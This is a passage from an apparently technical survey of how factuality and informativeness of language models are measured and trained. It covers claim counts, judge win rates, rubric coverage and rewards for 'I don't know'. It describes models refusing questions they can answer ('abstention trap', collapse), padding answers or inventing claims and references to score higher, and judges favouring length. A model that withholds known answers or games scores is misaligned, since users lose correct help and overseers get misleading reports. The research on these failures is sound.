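Some researchers count every claim, true or false. Gong and colleagues define informativeness this way, although their introduction describes it as the number of validated claims relative to length. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, report a "claim number" that includes unsupported and contradicted sentences, alongside separate measures of support and coverage. A model that invents more claims looks more informative on this kind of count. One of the models that Amatya and colleagues trained went from 27.6 claims per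 biography before training to 29.8 after, but its supported claims fell from 12.0 to 11.3, so its answers became longer and slightly less informative.

### Answers at several levels of detail

Counting claims is of little use when the answer is a single name or date. For these questions, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, created GRANOLA QA, in which each question comes with a list of correct answers ordered from the most specific to the least. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?", the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. An answer is accurate if it matches any level, and its informativeness is

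e^(−λ(i − 1))

where i is the most specific level it matches, counting from 1, and λ controls how quickly the credit falls. With λ = 0.5, the three answers earn 1, 0.61 and 0.37. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so a model can only gain on this score by guessing. Yona and colleagues therefore report accuracy as well, over the questions that the model does not decline.

The value of λ determines how specific a model should be. The model from the last section is 99% sure of Obama's country of birth, 85% sure of the city and 50% sure of the hospital. With λ = 0.5, its expected scores are 0.36 for the country, 0.52 for the city and 0.50 for the hospital, so it should name the city. With λ = 0.7, the city's expected score falls to 0.42, and the model should name the hospital even though it is only 50% sure of it.

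Multi-level grading can detect knowledge that ordinary grading misses. Yona and colleagues sampled several answers from a model and then had a language model state what they had in common. In their example, the sampled answers give three different dates in 1958 for Mark Bils's birth, and the combined answer is "1958", which is correct. Ordinary grading, which accepts only the full date, would mark it wrong. Accuracy on these combined answers was nearly 20 points higher with multi-level grading than with ordinary grading, compared with only about 5 points higher for the models' usual answers.

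Some of that gain may come from guessing, because a vague answer is easier to guess. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that a model could answer "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name. The lists can also include answers that require no knowledge, such as "a music label" when the question asks which music label represents a singer. Yona and colleagues found this problem in about 6% of the cases they checked by hand. Cohen and colleagues used the GRANOLA measure again in 2025.

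### Judging the whole answer

Another approach is to show a judge model two answers to the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the starting model, and ask which is better. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the trained model wins, so 50% means no overall change. Chen and colleagues use GPT-4o as the judge to catch answers that are true but beside the point. In one of their training runs, precision and the number of supported claims both rose far above the starting model's, but the win rate was only 36.9%.

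Judges are much less reliable at catching errors. Chen and colleagues note that even the best language models struggle to assess the factuality of long answers. In their tests, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made fewer supported claims than DeepSeek-V3 and had lower precision (44.7% against 55.0%), yet it won 55% of the comparisons.

A judge may also prefer an answer because it is longer. Lin and colleagues saw this bias in their automatic scorers for TruthfulQA. Dubois and colleagues published a length-controlled win rate in 2024 to correct for it. The correction can be small. In one of Amatya and colleagues' comparisons, it raised the win rate from 37.7% to 38.6%.

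Wang and colleagues point out that a preference between two answers doesn't identify what is missing from either. They use a rubric, which lists the points that a good answer to one particular question should contain. Some points are required and others are optional. If an answer covers r of R required points and o of O optional ones, its coverage is

0.8 × r/R if any required point is missing

0.8 + 0.2 × o/O if the answer covers all the required points

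Optional points therefore don't count until an answer covers all the required ones, and a question without optional points has a maximum score of 0.8. Filler doesn't raise the score, but neither does a relevant fact that is missing from the rubric. Wang and colleagues tried to reduce such gaps by having two language models write rubrics independently and a third merge them. The formula also has no penalty for errors, so an answer that covers every point keeps its full score even if it adds ten false statements. A developer who uses coverage as a training reward therefore needs a separate check on accuracy.

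### One question, three answers

To compare the measures, take the earlier question "Which Nobel Prizes did Marie Curie win, and what for?" and three possible answers:

- Terse: "She won the 1903 physics prize and the 1911 chemistry prize."
- Padded: "She won the 1903 physics prize and the 1911 chemistry prize. She was born in Warsaw in 1867, studied in Paris, married Pierre Curie, had two daughters and died in 1934."
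- Full, with one error: "She shared the 1903 physics prize with Pierre Curie and Ernest Rutherford for research on radiation, and won the 1911 chemistry prize alone for discovering polonium and radium."

The error is naming Rutherford instead of Henri Becquerel. For the multi-level score, suppose level 1 requires both prizes and the reason for each, level 2 requires only the prizes, and λ is 0.5. The rubric has four required points (the two prizes and the two reasons) and two optional ones (who shared the first prize, and that she won the second alone). The win rate compares each answer with the other two, assuming a judge that prefers whichever answer addresses more of the question, chooses the longer one in a tie and doesn't notice the error. Bold marks the highest score in each row.

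| Measure | Terse | Padded | Full, one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | **1.00** | **1.00** | 0.88 |
| All claims | 2 | **8** | **8** |
| Supported claims | 2 | **8** | 7 |
| F1@K with K = 2 | **1.00** | **1.00** | 0.93 |
| F1@K with K = 8 | 0.40 | **1.00** | 0.88 |
| Multi-level informativeness | 0.61 | 0.61 | **1.00** |
| Win rate | 0% | 50% | **100%** |
| Rubric coverage | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.90** |

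The padded answer ranks first or ties for first on all five measures that only count claims. (The rule in *VERISCORE* would set K to 8 here, the median number of claims in the three answers.) The full answer ranks first on the three measures that take the question into account, but they barely penalize its error. Naming Rutherford lowers its rubric score by 0.1 and doesn't change its other two scores. A stricter grader who rejected any reply containing a false statement would give the full answer 0 for multi-level informativeness, and it would then rank last.

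Amatya and colleagues also calculated a version of F1@K that credits a supported claim only if a language model classifies it as relevant to the prompt. If the irrelevant claims still count towards the total, the padded answer's score at K = 8 falls from 1.00 to 0.25, below the terse answer's 0.40.

### Errors by the checker

The table assumes that the checker is always right, but in practice it often fails to find evidence for a claim. Song and colleagues asked annotators to compare 320 claims from models' answers with the search results for each. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and left 135 undecided. VeriScore counts the last two groups as unsupported. The search results contradicted only about 6% of these unsupported claims, so a precision of 55% does not mean that the other 45% of claims are false.

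Amatya and colleagues found the same tendency in 2026. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The team also found that when they checked the same biographies from the untrained model against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, its precision fell from 35% to 14%. A model trained on such scores would lose reward for true claims that are hard to look up, which would further encourage it to keep to well-known facts.

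Vague claims often pass more easily than specific ones, because VeriScore accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it. In one biography, it rejected the claim that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was active in the civil rights movement in Mississippi, but accepted that she "was an activist". It also accepted two separate claims that she was a community leader. But a claim can also be too vague to verify. Song and colleagues' annotators could not verify a claim that a journal had published a systematic review on sex differences in the effects of nicotine, because it didn't specify which review.

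Mistakes can also occur earlier, when the checker divides an answer into claims. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted trivial statements such as "3.2 is a number". It also turned one remark about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place". VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, and annotators preferred its lists to SAFE's 93% of the time. Even so, Amatya and colleagues' two annotators agreed that 24 of the 300 claims they labelled were not claims at all. When the researchers ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists for fewer than half of them, so a small difference between two models in F or T may come from the extraction step alone.

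## Experiments on short questions: rewarding "I don't know"

Short questions avoid most of these measurement problems, because a judge only has to decide whether the model answered and, if so, whether the answer matches a reference. Researchers have used such questions to test what a model learns when the reward treats "I don't know" separately from correct and wrong answers.

### When only correct answers earn a reward

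Developers often train models on mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a model gets no reward for abstaining. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this affects how often models refuse to answer. They trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition problems. In every prompt, they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but they gave no reward for that reply.

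They then gave the models questions that have no answer, such as a word problem with a number missing, or "Where are all aliens located?" After training, refusals fell for every model, in some cases by more than 80%. The refusal rate of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one set of faulty word problems fell from 30% to 8%. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, once trained, refused at most 1% of each of the three test sets.

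To restore refusals, Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, which another model created by deleting a condition or making it vague. Refusing one of these earned a reward of 1, while refusing a solvable problem still earned 0. With this mixture, Llama refused 79% of the faulty word problems and 70% of the unanswerable factual questions. The smallest model barely changed on mathematics until 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. Where accuracy on solvable problems fell, it usually fell by 5 percentage points or less, but three of the four models lost 7 to 10 points on one set of 40 competition problems. Llama's average accuracy on solvable problems was about 25% when half the training problems were unanswerable, compared with 36% when none were.

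This reward still doesn't discourage guessing on a solvable problem, since a wrong answer and a refusal both earn 0. It trains a model to notice faults in the question rather than gaps in its own knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, but all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so we can't tell whether it became too cautious to answer a factual question such as who wrote *Middlemarch*.

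### Penalising wrong answers

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used questions that do have answers, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The team, mostly at Meta, trained two models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. They ran each experiment with and without retrieval (giving the model documents found by a search). For comparison, they trained with a binary reward that treated abstentions as errors.

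The table gives averages over the four test sets, as percentages of all questions. Each abstention figure is 100 minus the percentages of correct and wrong answers.

| Model | Training | Correct | Abstaining | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no retrieval | None | 32.1 | 14.8 | 53.1 |
| | Binary | 36.7 | 0.0 | 63.3 |
| | Three-way | 31.0 | 48.5 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no retrieval | None | 22.7 | 15.9 | 61.4 |
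| | Binary | 28.6 | 0.8 | 70.6 |
| | Three-way | 18.6 | 68.5 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval | None | 37.7 | 8.2 | 54.1 |
| | Binary | 52.2 | 0.1 | 47.7 |
| | Three-way | 44.4 | 36.8 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrieval | None | 38.6 | 14.9 | 46.5 |
| | Binary | 47.9 | 2.0 | 50.1 |
| | Three-way | 37.6 | 47.8 | 14.6 |

Without retrieval, the three-way reward removed most of Llama's wrong answers, and Llama still gave almost as many correct answers as before. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 38% to 60%. Qwen, however, lost nearly a fifth of its correct answers.

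The loss of correct answers looks larger in comparison with the binary reward, which shows how many questions the same model could have learned to answer. With retrieval, Llama's abstention rate was 36.7 percentage points higher under the three-way reward than under the binary one. Its share of wrong answers was 28.9 points lower and its share of correct answers 7.8 points lower, so on balance about one in five of the extra abstentions replaced a correct answer. This is a good trade if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct answer does good, but not for a user who checks every answer anyway.

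Much of the abstention was appropriate. On CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, Llama trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the binary reward was wrong nearly every time. But on MuSiQue, which has harder questions, wrong answers still outnumbered correct ones in all four set-ups, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher.

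Wei and colleagues also tried identifying in advance what the model didn't know. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was correct, rewarded abstention with +1 instead of 0. This did slightly worse than the plain three-way reward. The plain reward also worked on a 32-billion-parameter model, the largest in this section's experiments, where wrong answers on CRAG fell from 27.1% to 18.2% and correct answers rose by about 2 percentage points.

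One variant failed badly because it judged answers with a program that looked for an exact match to the reference, instead of with a language model. Llama abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right. The program had marked many correct answers as wrong because their wording differed from the reference, so answering seemed to earn less reward than abstaining on almost every question.

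### A small credit for refusing

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues at Xiaomi and Peking University, 2025) uses a reward that encourages much less caution than TruthRL's. A correct answer scores 1, a refusal 0.1, a wrong answer 0 and a reply in the wrong format −0.2. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the chance of being right is above 10%, compared with 50% for TruthRL.

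They trained two models, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, using a version of GRPO without a KL penalty. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B went from 33.7% correct and 65.9% wrong to 45.4% correct and 28.9% wrong. It had almost never abstained before training, but afterwards it abstained on about a quarter of the questions. On the much harder SimpleQA, its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0% and its correct answers from 2.7% to 1.8%. After training, only about 12% of its attempted SimpleQA answers were right. On average, such attempts would lose points under TruthRL's reward, but they would score slightly better than abstaining at a threshold of 10%.

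We can't attribute these results to the short-question reward alone, because the same training run also included math problems, a quarter of them unanswerable, and long answers with a separate reward.

Wang and colleagues found that the models learned caution much faster than they learned to answer correctly. MiMo's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell steeply over roughly the first 40 training steps, and its accuracy began to climb only after that. The caution also depended on the prompt. In a separate run, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the researchers removed the instruction from all the test prompts, the model stopped refusing unanswerable questions altogether. They recommend including such an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before a user's message.

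### How GRPO can slide into constant abstention

A model can become cautious this quickly because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If a model answers a hard question eight times under the +1/0/−1 reward, with six wrong answers and two abstentions, the average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each abstention gets an advantage of (0 + 0.75)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. The update makes abstaining more likely, so the next group for a similar question will probably contain more abstentions.

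| Group of eight | Advantage of a wrong answer | Advantage of an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstaining | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 4 wrong, 4 abstaining | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 1 wrong, 7 abstaining | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 8 abstaining | none in group | 0 |

Abstention becomes more likely at every stage until all eight replies abstain. Every reward then equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the reward no longer changes the model. Because the model has stopped answering, it can't produce the correct answer it would need to learn that answering can bring a higher reward.

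A correct answer earlier on can counter this. If one of the six wrong answers had been right, it would have had an advantage of +2.12, compared with +0.71 for each abstention. But a model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time has a 53% chance of getting all six attempts wrong.

A smaller credit for abstaining doesn't help in these groups. Under the Xiaomi reward, the six wrong answers get 0 and the two abstentions get 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the same advantages of −0.58 and +1.73. The smaller credit matters only when a group also contains a correct answer.

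In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2026) observed this slide and called it the "abstention trap". They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with TruthRL's reward on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning. With larger batches, accuracy still dropped early, but less severely. They also found that most groups that mixed abstentions with other replies contained no correct answers.

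### Adapting the reward to what the model knows

KARL's remedy is to base the reward for an abstention on the other replies in its group. A correct answer always gets +1 and a wrong answer always gets −1. If at least one reply in the group is correct, the question counts as within the model's knowledge, and abstentions get −1. If no reply is correct, abstentions get +1.

This is a generous definition of knowledge. A question that the model gets right 10% of the time has a 57% chance of counting as known, because only one of the eight attempts in a group has to be correct.

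The adaptive reward still favours abstaining in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions. Gao and colleagues therefore added a first stage of training in which half the questions use a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Wrong answers and abstentions get the same reward on those questions, so a group without a correct answer has no effect. The second stage uses the adaptive reward for every question.

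The table compares the results on Natural Questions. Net score is correct minus wrong answers, which is the three-way reward. Gao and colleagues ranked the methods by Rely, which is (1 − U)(1 − W) + U × C, where C, U and W are the shares of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. The table shows Rely multiplied by 100.

| Model | Training | Correct / abstaining / wrong (%) | Net score | Rely |
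|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | −16.6 | 44.3 |
| | Binary | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | +12.6 | 56.3 |
| | Three-way | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | +23.4 | 59.8 |
| | KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | **+26.0** | **66.8** |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 | −21.5 | 44.9 |
| | Binary | 37.0 / 0.0 / 63.0 | −26.0 | 37.0 |
| | Three-way | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 | **+6.8** | 26.0 |
| | KARL | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 | +2.1 | **51.3** |

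KARL is better on both scores for Llama, but the ranking for Qwen depends on which score is used. The three-way reward cut Qwen's share of correct answers by almost half, and the resulting model's Rely score is well below the untrained model's. Its net score is still the highest of the four, because nearly every answer it withheld would have been wrong or was offset by an error it avoided. Whether this model is too cautious depends on how bad a wrong answer is, and Rely reflects one particular judgment about that.

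Gao and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, and the results suggest that the first stage matters more than the adaptive reward. With the adaptive reward alone, Llama answered 36.0% of questions correctly and 14.0% wrongly, close to its results with the ordinary three-way reward. With only binary rewards in the first stage, Llama stopped abstaining. The second stage could not restore abstention because none of the sampled replies abstained, so there was nothing to reinforce. This is the reverse of the abstention trap, and it also suggests a limit on how far developers can separate training a model to answer from training it to abstain.

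The training also made Llama more cautious on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4% after training with the three-way reward on Natural Questions, and it abstained on 28.1% of the tasks. With KARL, its accuracy was 62.5% and it abstained on 11.3%.

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the +1/0/−1 reward but added 1 − 2q to each abstention's advantage, where q is the share of attempted answers in the group that were correct. This raises the advantage of abstaining on hard questions and lowers it on easy ones. In the group with six wrong answers, q is 0 and the abstention's advantage rises from 1.73 to 2.73, which should make the trap worse. They reported no collapse, but they trained for only 20 steps on 656 questions. Their method had a better abstention score than the ordinary three-way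 reward on 17 of 31 test sets in a single run with Llama, which is too little to show that the adjustment helps.

### The collapse law

The trap might seem to be a quirk of GRPO, but Che and colleagues show that a model can collapse into abstention without it. They treat the decision to answer as a switch. Let a be the probability of answering, controlled by a number v through a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), and let v₀ be the value in the starting model. If answering gains m points on average, the expected reward is a × m. A small change in v changes a by a(1 − a) times as much, and training with a KL penalty of strength β pushes v in proportion to

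a(1 − a) × [ m − β(v − v₀) ]

The term with m comes from the reward, and the term with β comes from the KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards the starting model. Both are multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.09 when the model answers 90% of the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and 0.0001 when it answers once in ten thousand. The KL penalty's pull therefore fades as the model gets close to never answering.

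The penalty for never answering is also small. If a model that starts by answering 90% of the time stops answering altogether, its divergence from the starting model is log(1/0.1), or 2.3. With β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.023 points per question. The divergence in the other direction, from the starting model to the trained one, would grow without limit as the model's answer rate approached zero, but developers don't normally use it.

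None of this would matter if every question had its own switch. Easy questions, where m is positive, would move towards being answered and hard ones towards abstention. Che and colleagues prove that collapse needs three conditions in the class of models they analyse:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The decisions for all questions depend on the same few parameters, through a confidence signal that can vary only within fixed limits.
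- Abstaining is an action that the model chooses during training.

Suppose the model has an 80% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 10% chance on the other half, with a penalty of 1 for errors. Answering everything scores −0.10 on average, while answering only the easy half would score +0.30. But the average update to the shared parameters favours abstaining, so the model begins to abstain on the easy questions too.

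A simplified case shows how fast this happens. In it, all questions share one v, answering loses d points on average, and the KL penalty is negligible. Once a is small, v falls at a rate of about a × d, so the probability a falls at a rate of about a² × d and 1/a grows by about d per unit of time. After a long time t, a is about 1/(d × t), and the average reward is −a × d, or about −1/t. The theorem proves nearly the same result for a switch with four parameters. For a limited period, the average reward is below zero by between a multiple of 1/(t log² t) and a multiple of 1/t. A developer would see the reward rise steadily from −0.10 towards 0 and could easily mistake this for progress.

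In the theory, a collapsed model can eventually learn to tell easy questions from hard ones and start answering again, but the time this takes grows exponentially with how much its confidence signal has to be amplified.

Che and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions. They forced the first token of each reply to be either "answer" or "refuse", so they could read the probability of answering directly. To see whether the model would refuse questions it knew the answers to, they used 500 separate questions that it could reliably answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1% in all three runs. When the researchers made it answer anyway, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had become evasive without losing the knowledge.

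The reward signal from the hard questions caused the collapse. In a control run, the researchers removed that signal and kept everything else the same, and the median probability of answering stayed at 100%. They ran both versions with a training method that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so GRPO's normalisation can't explain the collapse. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly, answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps and then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900.

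They also prove that discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling new ones, a common fix that Wang and colleagues used, doesn't prevent the collapse. The fix leaves the expected push from the reward unchanged for each answer the model generates. Wang and colleagues' models probably avoided collapse because of the 10% threshold. Both models answered more than a third of TriviaQA questions correctly before training, so on questions like those, always answering would have earned more reward on average than abstaining.

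### Why TruthRL did not collapse

TruthRL's models kept answering under a penalty of 1, but Che and colleagues argue that this doesn't contradict their theorem. GRPO tends to replace the chosen penalty with 1, which has no effect when the penalty is already 1. Curated questions or retrieved documents may also have raised the average reward for answering above the reward for abstaining, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. Even if it does, they add, a reward that is still rising at the end of a normal training run doesn't rule out collapse.

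The argument that answering gains points on average fits the runs with retrieval, where, before training, both models correctly answered more than half of the CRAG questions they attempted. It fits less well without retrieval. There, Qwen got only 39% of its attempts right, so answering everything would have lost points if the training questions were about as hard as the test questions. After training, Qwen still answered about a third of the CRAG questions and got 74% of those right, so it had become selective rather than collapsed.

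A likelier explanation for that run is that the model could tell its good answers from its bad ones better than the theorem assumes. Che and colleagues note that their results don't cover a switch that draws on the model's internal state without fixed limits, and that such a switch can escape collapse. They built their training mixture to meet the conditions for collapse, used only Qwen2.5 models, and didn't test refusals in the model's own words, which have no special first token. Their experiments show that collapse can happen in a real language model, but not how often it would happen in ordinary training. KARL's run with a batch size of 64 is evidence that collapse isn't confined to their set-up.

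### Training confidence and abstaining later

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to stop letting the model abstain during training. It must answer every question and also report a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and α is a constant. The developers apply a threshold only when they deploy the model, showing the answer if c is high enough and "I don't know" if it isn't. They can then change the threshold without training the model again.

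If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward changes with the reported confidence c at a rate of 2(p − c). The expected reward is highest when c equals p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being correct. The push towards p doesn't fade as c approaches zero, unlike the push on the switch.

The term α × Y keeps the model from gaining by giving answers that it knows are wrong and reporting no confidence in them. Without it, a model that honestly reports a confidence of p earns 1 − p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.79 when p is 30% but 1 when p is zero. Che and colleagues prove that if α is above 1, an answer that is more likely to be correct always earns more on average. They used a value of 2.

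For the smaller model, the share of questions above the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model ended with 98% of questions above the threshold and 94% accuracy. However, the researchers used a small added component to read the confidence from the model's internal state. Training a model to state its confidence reliably in words may be harder.

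### From short questions to long answers

All of these rewards depend on classifying a reply as correct, wrong or abstaining, which works poorly for a long answer that is mostly true. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their reward less suited to long answers.

Experiments on short questions also can't show whether a reward encourages a model to leave out doubtful details, state them vaguely or add filler, because an answer that is just a name or a date leaves little room for any of these. They can't show either whether a model that has learned to say "I don't know" about a doubtful fact will leave just that fact out of a biography or refuse to write the biography at all.

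The Xiaomi and Peking University experiment gives some reason to worry about the last possibility. After training, Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the biography prompts from *FActScore*, and MiMo refused about 20%. Wang and colleagues interpret this as caution carrying over from short questions to long ones, but the models had also trained on long answers with an all-or-nothing reward, which could also have caused the refusals. When measuring the accuracy of whole answers, they counted each refusal as fully correct.

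## Experiments that teach by chosen examples

A model that has learned to say "I don't know" to a trivia question may still not know how to leave a doubtful date out of a biography, but developers can teach it how by choosing the answers it trains on. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) automated this choice in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They sampled ten biographies of each person, scored each one for factual precision, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the higher-scoring biography in every pair with different scores. *FLAME* (2024) describes the same procedure, which gives up to 45 pairs per person. The preferred biography is often the shorter one, so Chen and colleagues at Meta later paired only answers of similar length to keep the model from simply learning to write less. *Mask-DPO* (2025) describes another remedy, in which the model learns only from the correct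 content of the preferred answer and the incorrect content of the rejected one. This way, the model doesn't learn to avoid a true sentence because of an error elsewhere in the answer.

Training a model for precision doesn't always reduce the number of correct claims it makes. Meta's Llama-1 made 13.8 supported and 12.2 unsupported claims per biography before Tian and colleagues trained it on pairs, and 14.8 and 3.8 afterwards, a 28% drop in total claims. For Llama-2, supported claims rose from 12.2 to 17.1 and unsupported claims fell from 5.2 to 2.0. The team also tried a version that didn't need Wikipedia. They turned each claim into a question, asked a model that question 20 times and used the share of the most common answer as a measure of confidence. Training on pairs chosen this way also reduced errors, but supported claims fell to 10.6 for Llama-1 and 11.3 for Llama-2.

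### Teaching a model to be more specific

In these experiments, a more specific claim earned no extra credit. Cohen and colleagues gave extra credit for specificity by training on 3,000 questions whose correct answers they had sorted into levels. A third of the questions came from GRANOLA QA, where the levels run from specific to vague. The rest came from QAMPARI and RoMEQA, where the answers are lists and the levels measure completeness. Any one correct item is at the lowest level, any two are one level higher, and the full list is at the top.

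Training has two stages. In the first, the model answers each question, and its answer determines what it learns:

- If the answer is correct but not at the top level, the model trains on a random answer from the next level up. After "the United States", for example, it might train on "Honolulu".
- If the answer is already at the top level, the model skips the question.
- If the answer is wrong, the model trains on "I don't know".

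In the second stage, Cohen and colleagues scored answers with the reward from the birthplace calculation and used these scores to choose pairs for DPO. Standard DPO uses only which answer in a pair is better, not by how much. This should change how specific the model becomes. A model that is 99% sure of a country and 85% sure of a city would get a higher expected reward by naming the country. But a correct city always scores higher than the country, so over many such questions the city would score higher in about 85% of the comparisons, and DPO would favour naming it.

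This difference hardly showed up in the only test that could have revealed it. Cohen and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter model directly on the reward with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older online reinforcement learning algorithm. The model's informativeness on GRANOLA QA was 52.4 with PPO and 51.9 with DPO. They used only DPO for the larger models.

The table gives the GRANOLA QA results for Llama-3.1-8B.

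| Training | Accuracy | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1 | 53.4 |
| None, but with a prompt asking for detail or abstention | 71.2 | 56.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the most specific answers | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| First stage only | 64.8 | 57.4 |
| Second stage only | 64.5 | 61.1 |
| Both stages | **74.8** | **64.2** |

Without any training, the prompt alone produced 10.1 of the 13.7 points of improvement in accuracy. It raised informativeness by only 3.4 points, compared with 10.8 for the two stages together. The second stage produced 7.7 of those 10.8 points on its own.

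Neither stage alone matched the accuracy of plain fine-tuning, but the two together exceeded it. Cohen and colleagues explain that without the first stage, the model cannot abstain and often gives false answers instead. KARL had a similar problem when its first stage removed every abstention.

On QAMPARI's list questions, the share of correct items that the model supplied rose from 8.9% to 17.4%, but its precision stayed at about 22%. Its longer lists therefore contained about twice as many correct items and about twice as many wrong ones.

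The training also changed how the model handled ordinary factual questions. Cohen and colleagues reported precision over the questions the model attempted and recall over all questions, so we can calculate the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The untrained model answered every question.

| Test set | Correct before (%) | Correct / abstaining / wrong after (%) |
|---|---|---|
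| TriviaQA | 53.5 | 47.2 / 32.7 / 20.1 |
| PopQA | 38.5 | 35.9 / 45.2 / 18.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 34.9 | 26.2 / 55.9 / 17.9 |
| Natural Questions | 28.9 | 21.5 / 65.2 / 13.3 |
| PIQA | 80.2 | 75.1 / 13.6 / 11.3 |

On Natural Questions, the model lost a quarter of its correct answers, but its wrong answers fell from 71% to 13%. The trade-off was least favourable on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, which the model already answered well. On balance, more than a third of the abstentions on PIQA replaced a correct answer, compared with about one in nine on Natural Questions.

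Cohen and colleagues conclude that accuracy and informativeness can improve together. Both improved on GRANOLA QA, but on these five sets the 8-billion-parameter model gave fewer correct answers after training than before. A user who wanted as many correct answers as possible, and could check them, would do better with the original model.

The informativeness results come from the test portions of the same three question sets that supplied the training data, so they don't show whether the preference for detail carries over to other kinds of questions. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of the trained model's errors and found that 13% were answers much longer than the original model's. They suspect the model had partly learned to treat length as informativeness. They also note that the method can teach a model to abstain when its answer was partly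 correct.

### Why instructive answers can teach a model to invent

Another weakness of the first stage is that it trains the model on a more specific answer without checking whether the model can already produce that answer. If a model can name only the country, training it to name the city may teach it to guess cities.

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, studied this problem in ordinary instruction fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns from example answers how to respond to requests. Developers want detailed examples, so writers include facts that the model may have barely seen in pretraining. One answer in LIMA, a well-known set of such examples, cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" for the claim that glial cells in the brain migrate. A model that doesn't know this reference can still learn that good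 answers contain specific references, and it may then make up references when answering other questions.

To find unfamiliar claims, Wu and colleagues used a measure called claim-conditioned probability. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a claim, the model lists the alternatives it considers likely. A second model sorts these into alternatives that would keep the meaning, contradict it or say something unrelated. The score for the token is

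probability of keeping the meaning / (probability of keeping the meaning + probability of contradicting it)

Suppose a training answer states that Marie Curie died in 1934, and after "died in" the model gives "1934" a probability of 60%, other years 20% and places such as "France" 20%. The places don't contradict the date, so the token's score leaves them out and is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This keeps the model's uncertainty about the year separate from its uncertainty about which fact comes next. The uncertainty of the whole claim is 1 minus the product of its token scores. If every other token scores 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.25.

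Wu and colleagues labelled the most uncertain quarter of the claims in each training set as unfamiliar and compared two ways to handle them. UNIT-cut removes the unfamiliar claims and has a language model rewrite the rest as a fluent answer, or replaces the answer with an apology if every claim is unfamiliar. UNIT-ref keeps the original answer and adds a "reflection" that lists the unfamiliar claims, or gives a general warning if there are more than ten.

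Since people wrote the training answers with care, most of the claims that UNIT-cut removes are presumably true. It removes them to avoid teaching the model to make claims beyond its knowledge, not to correct the training data.

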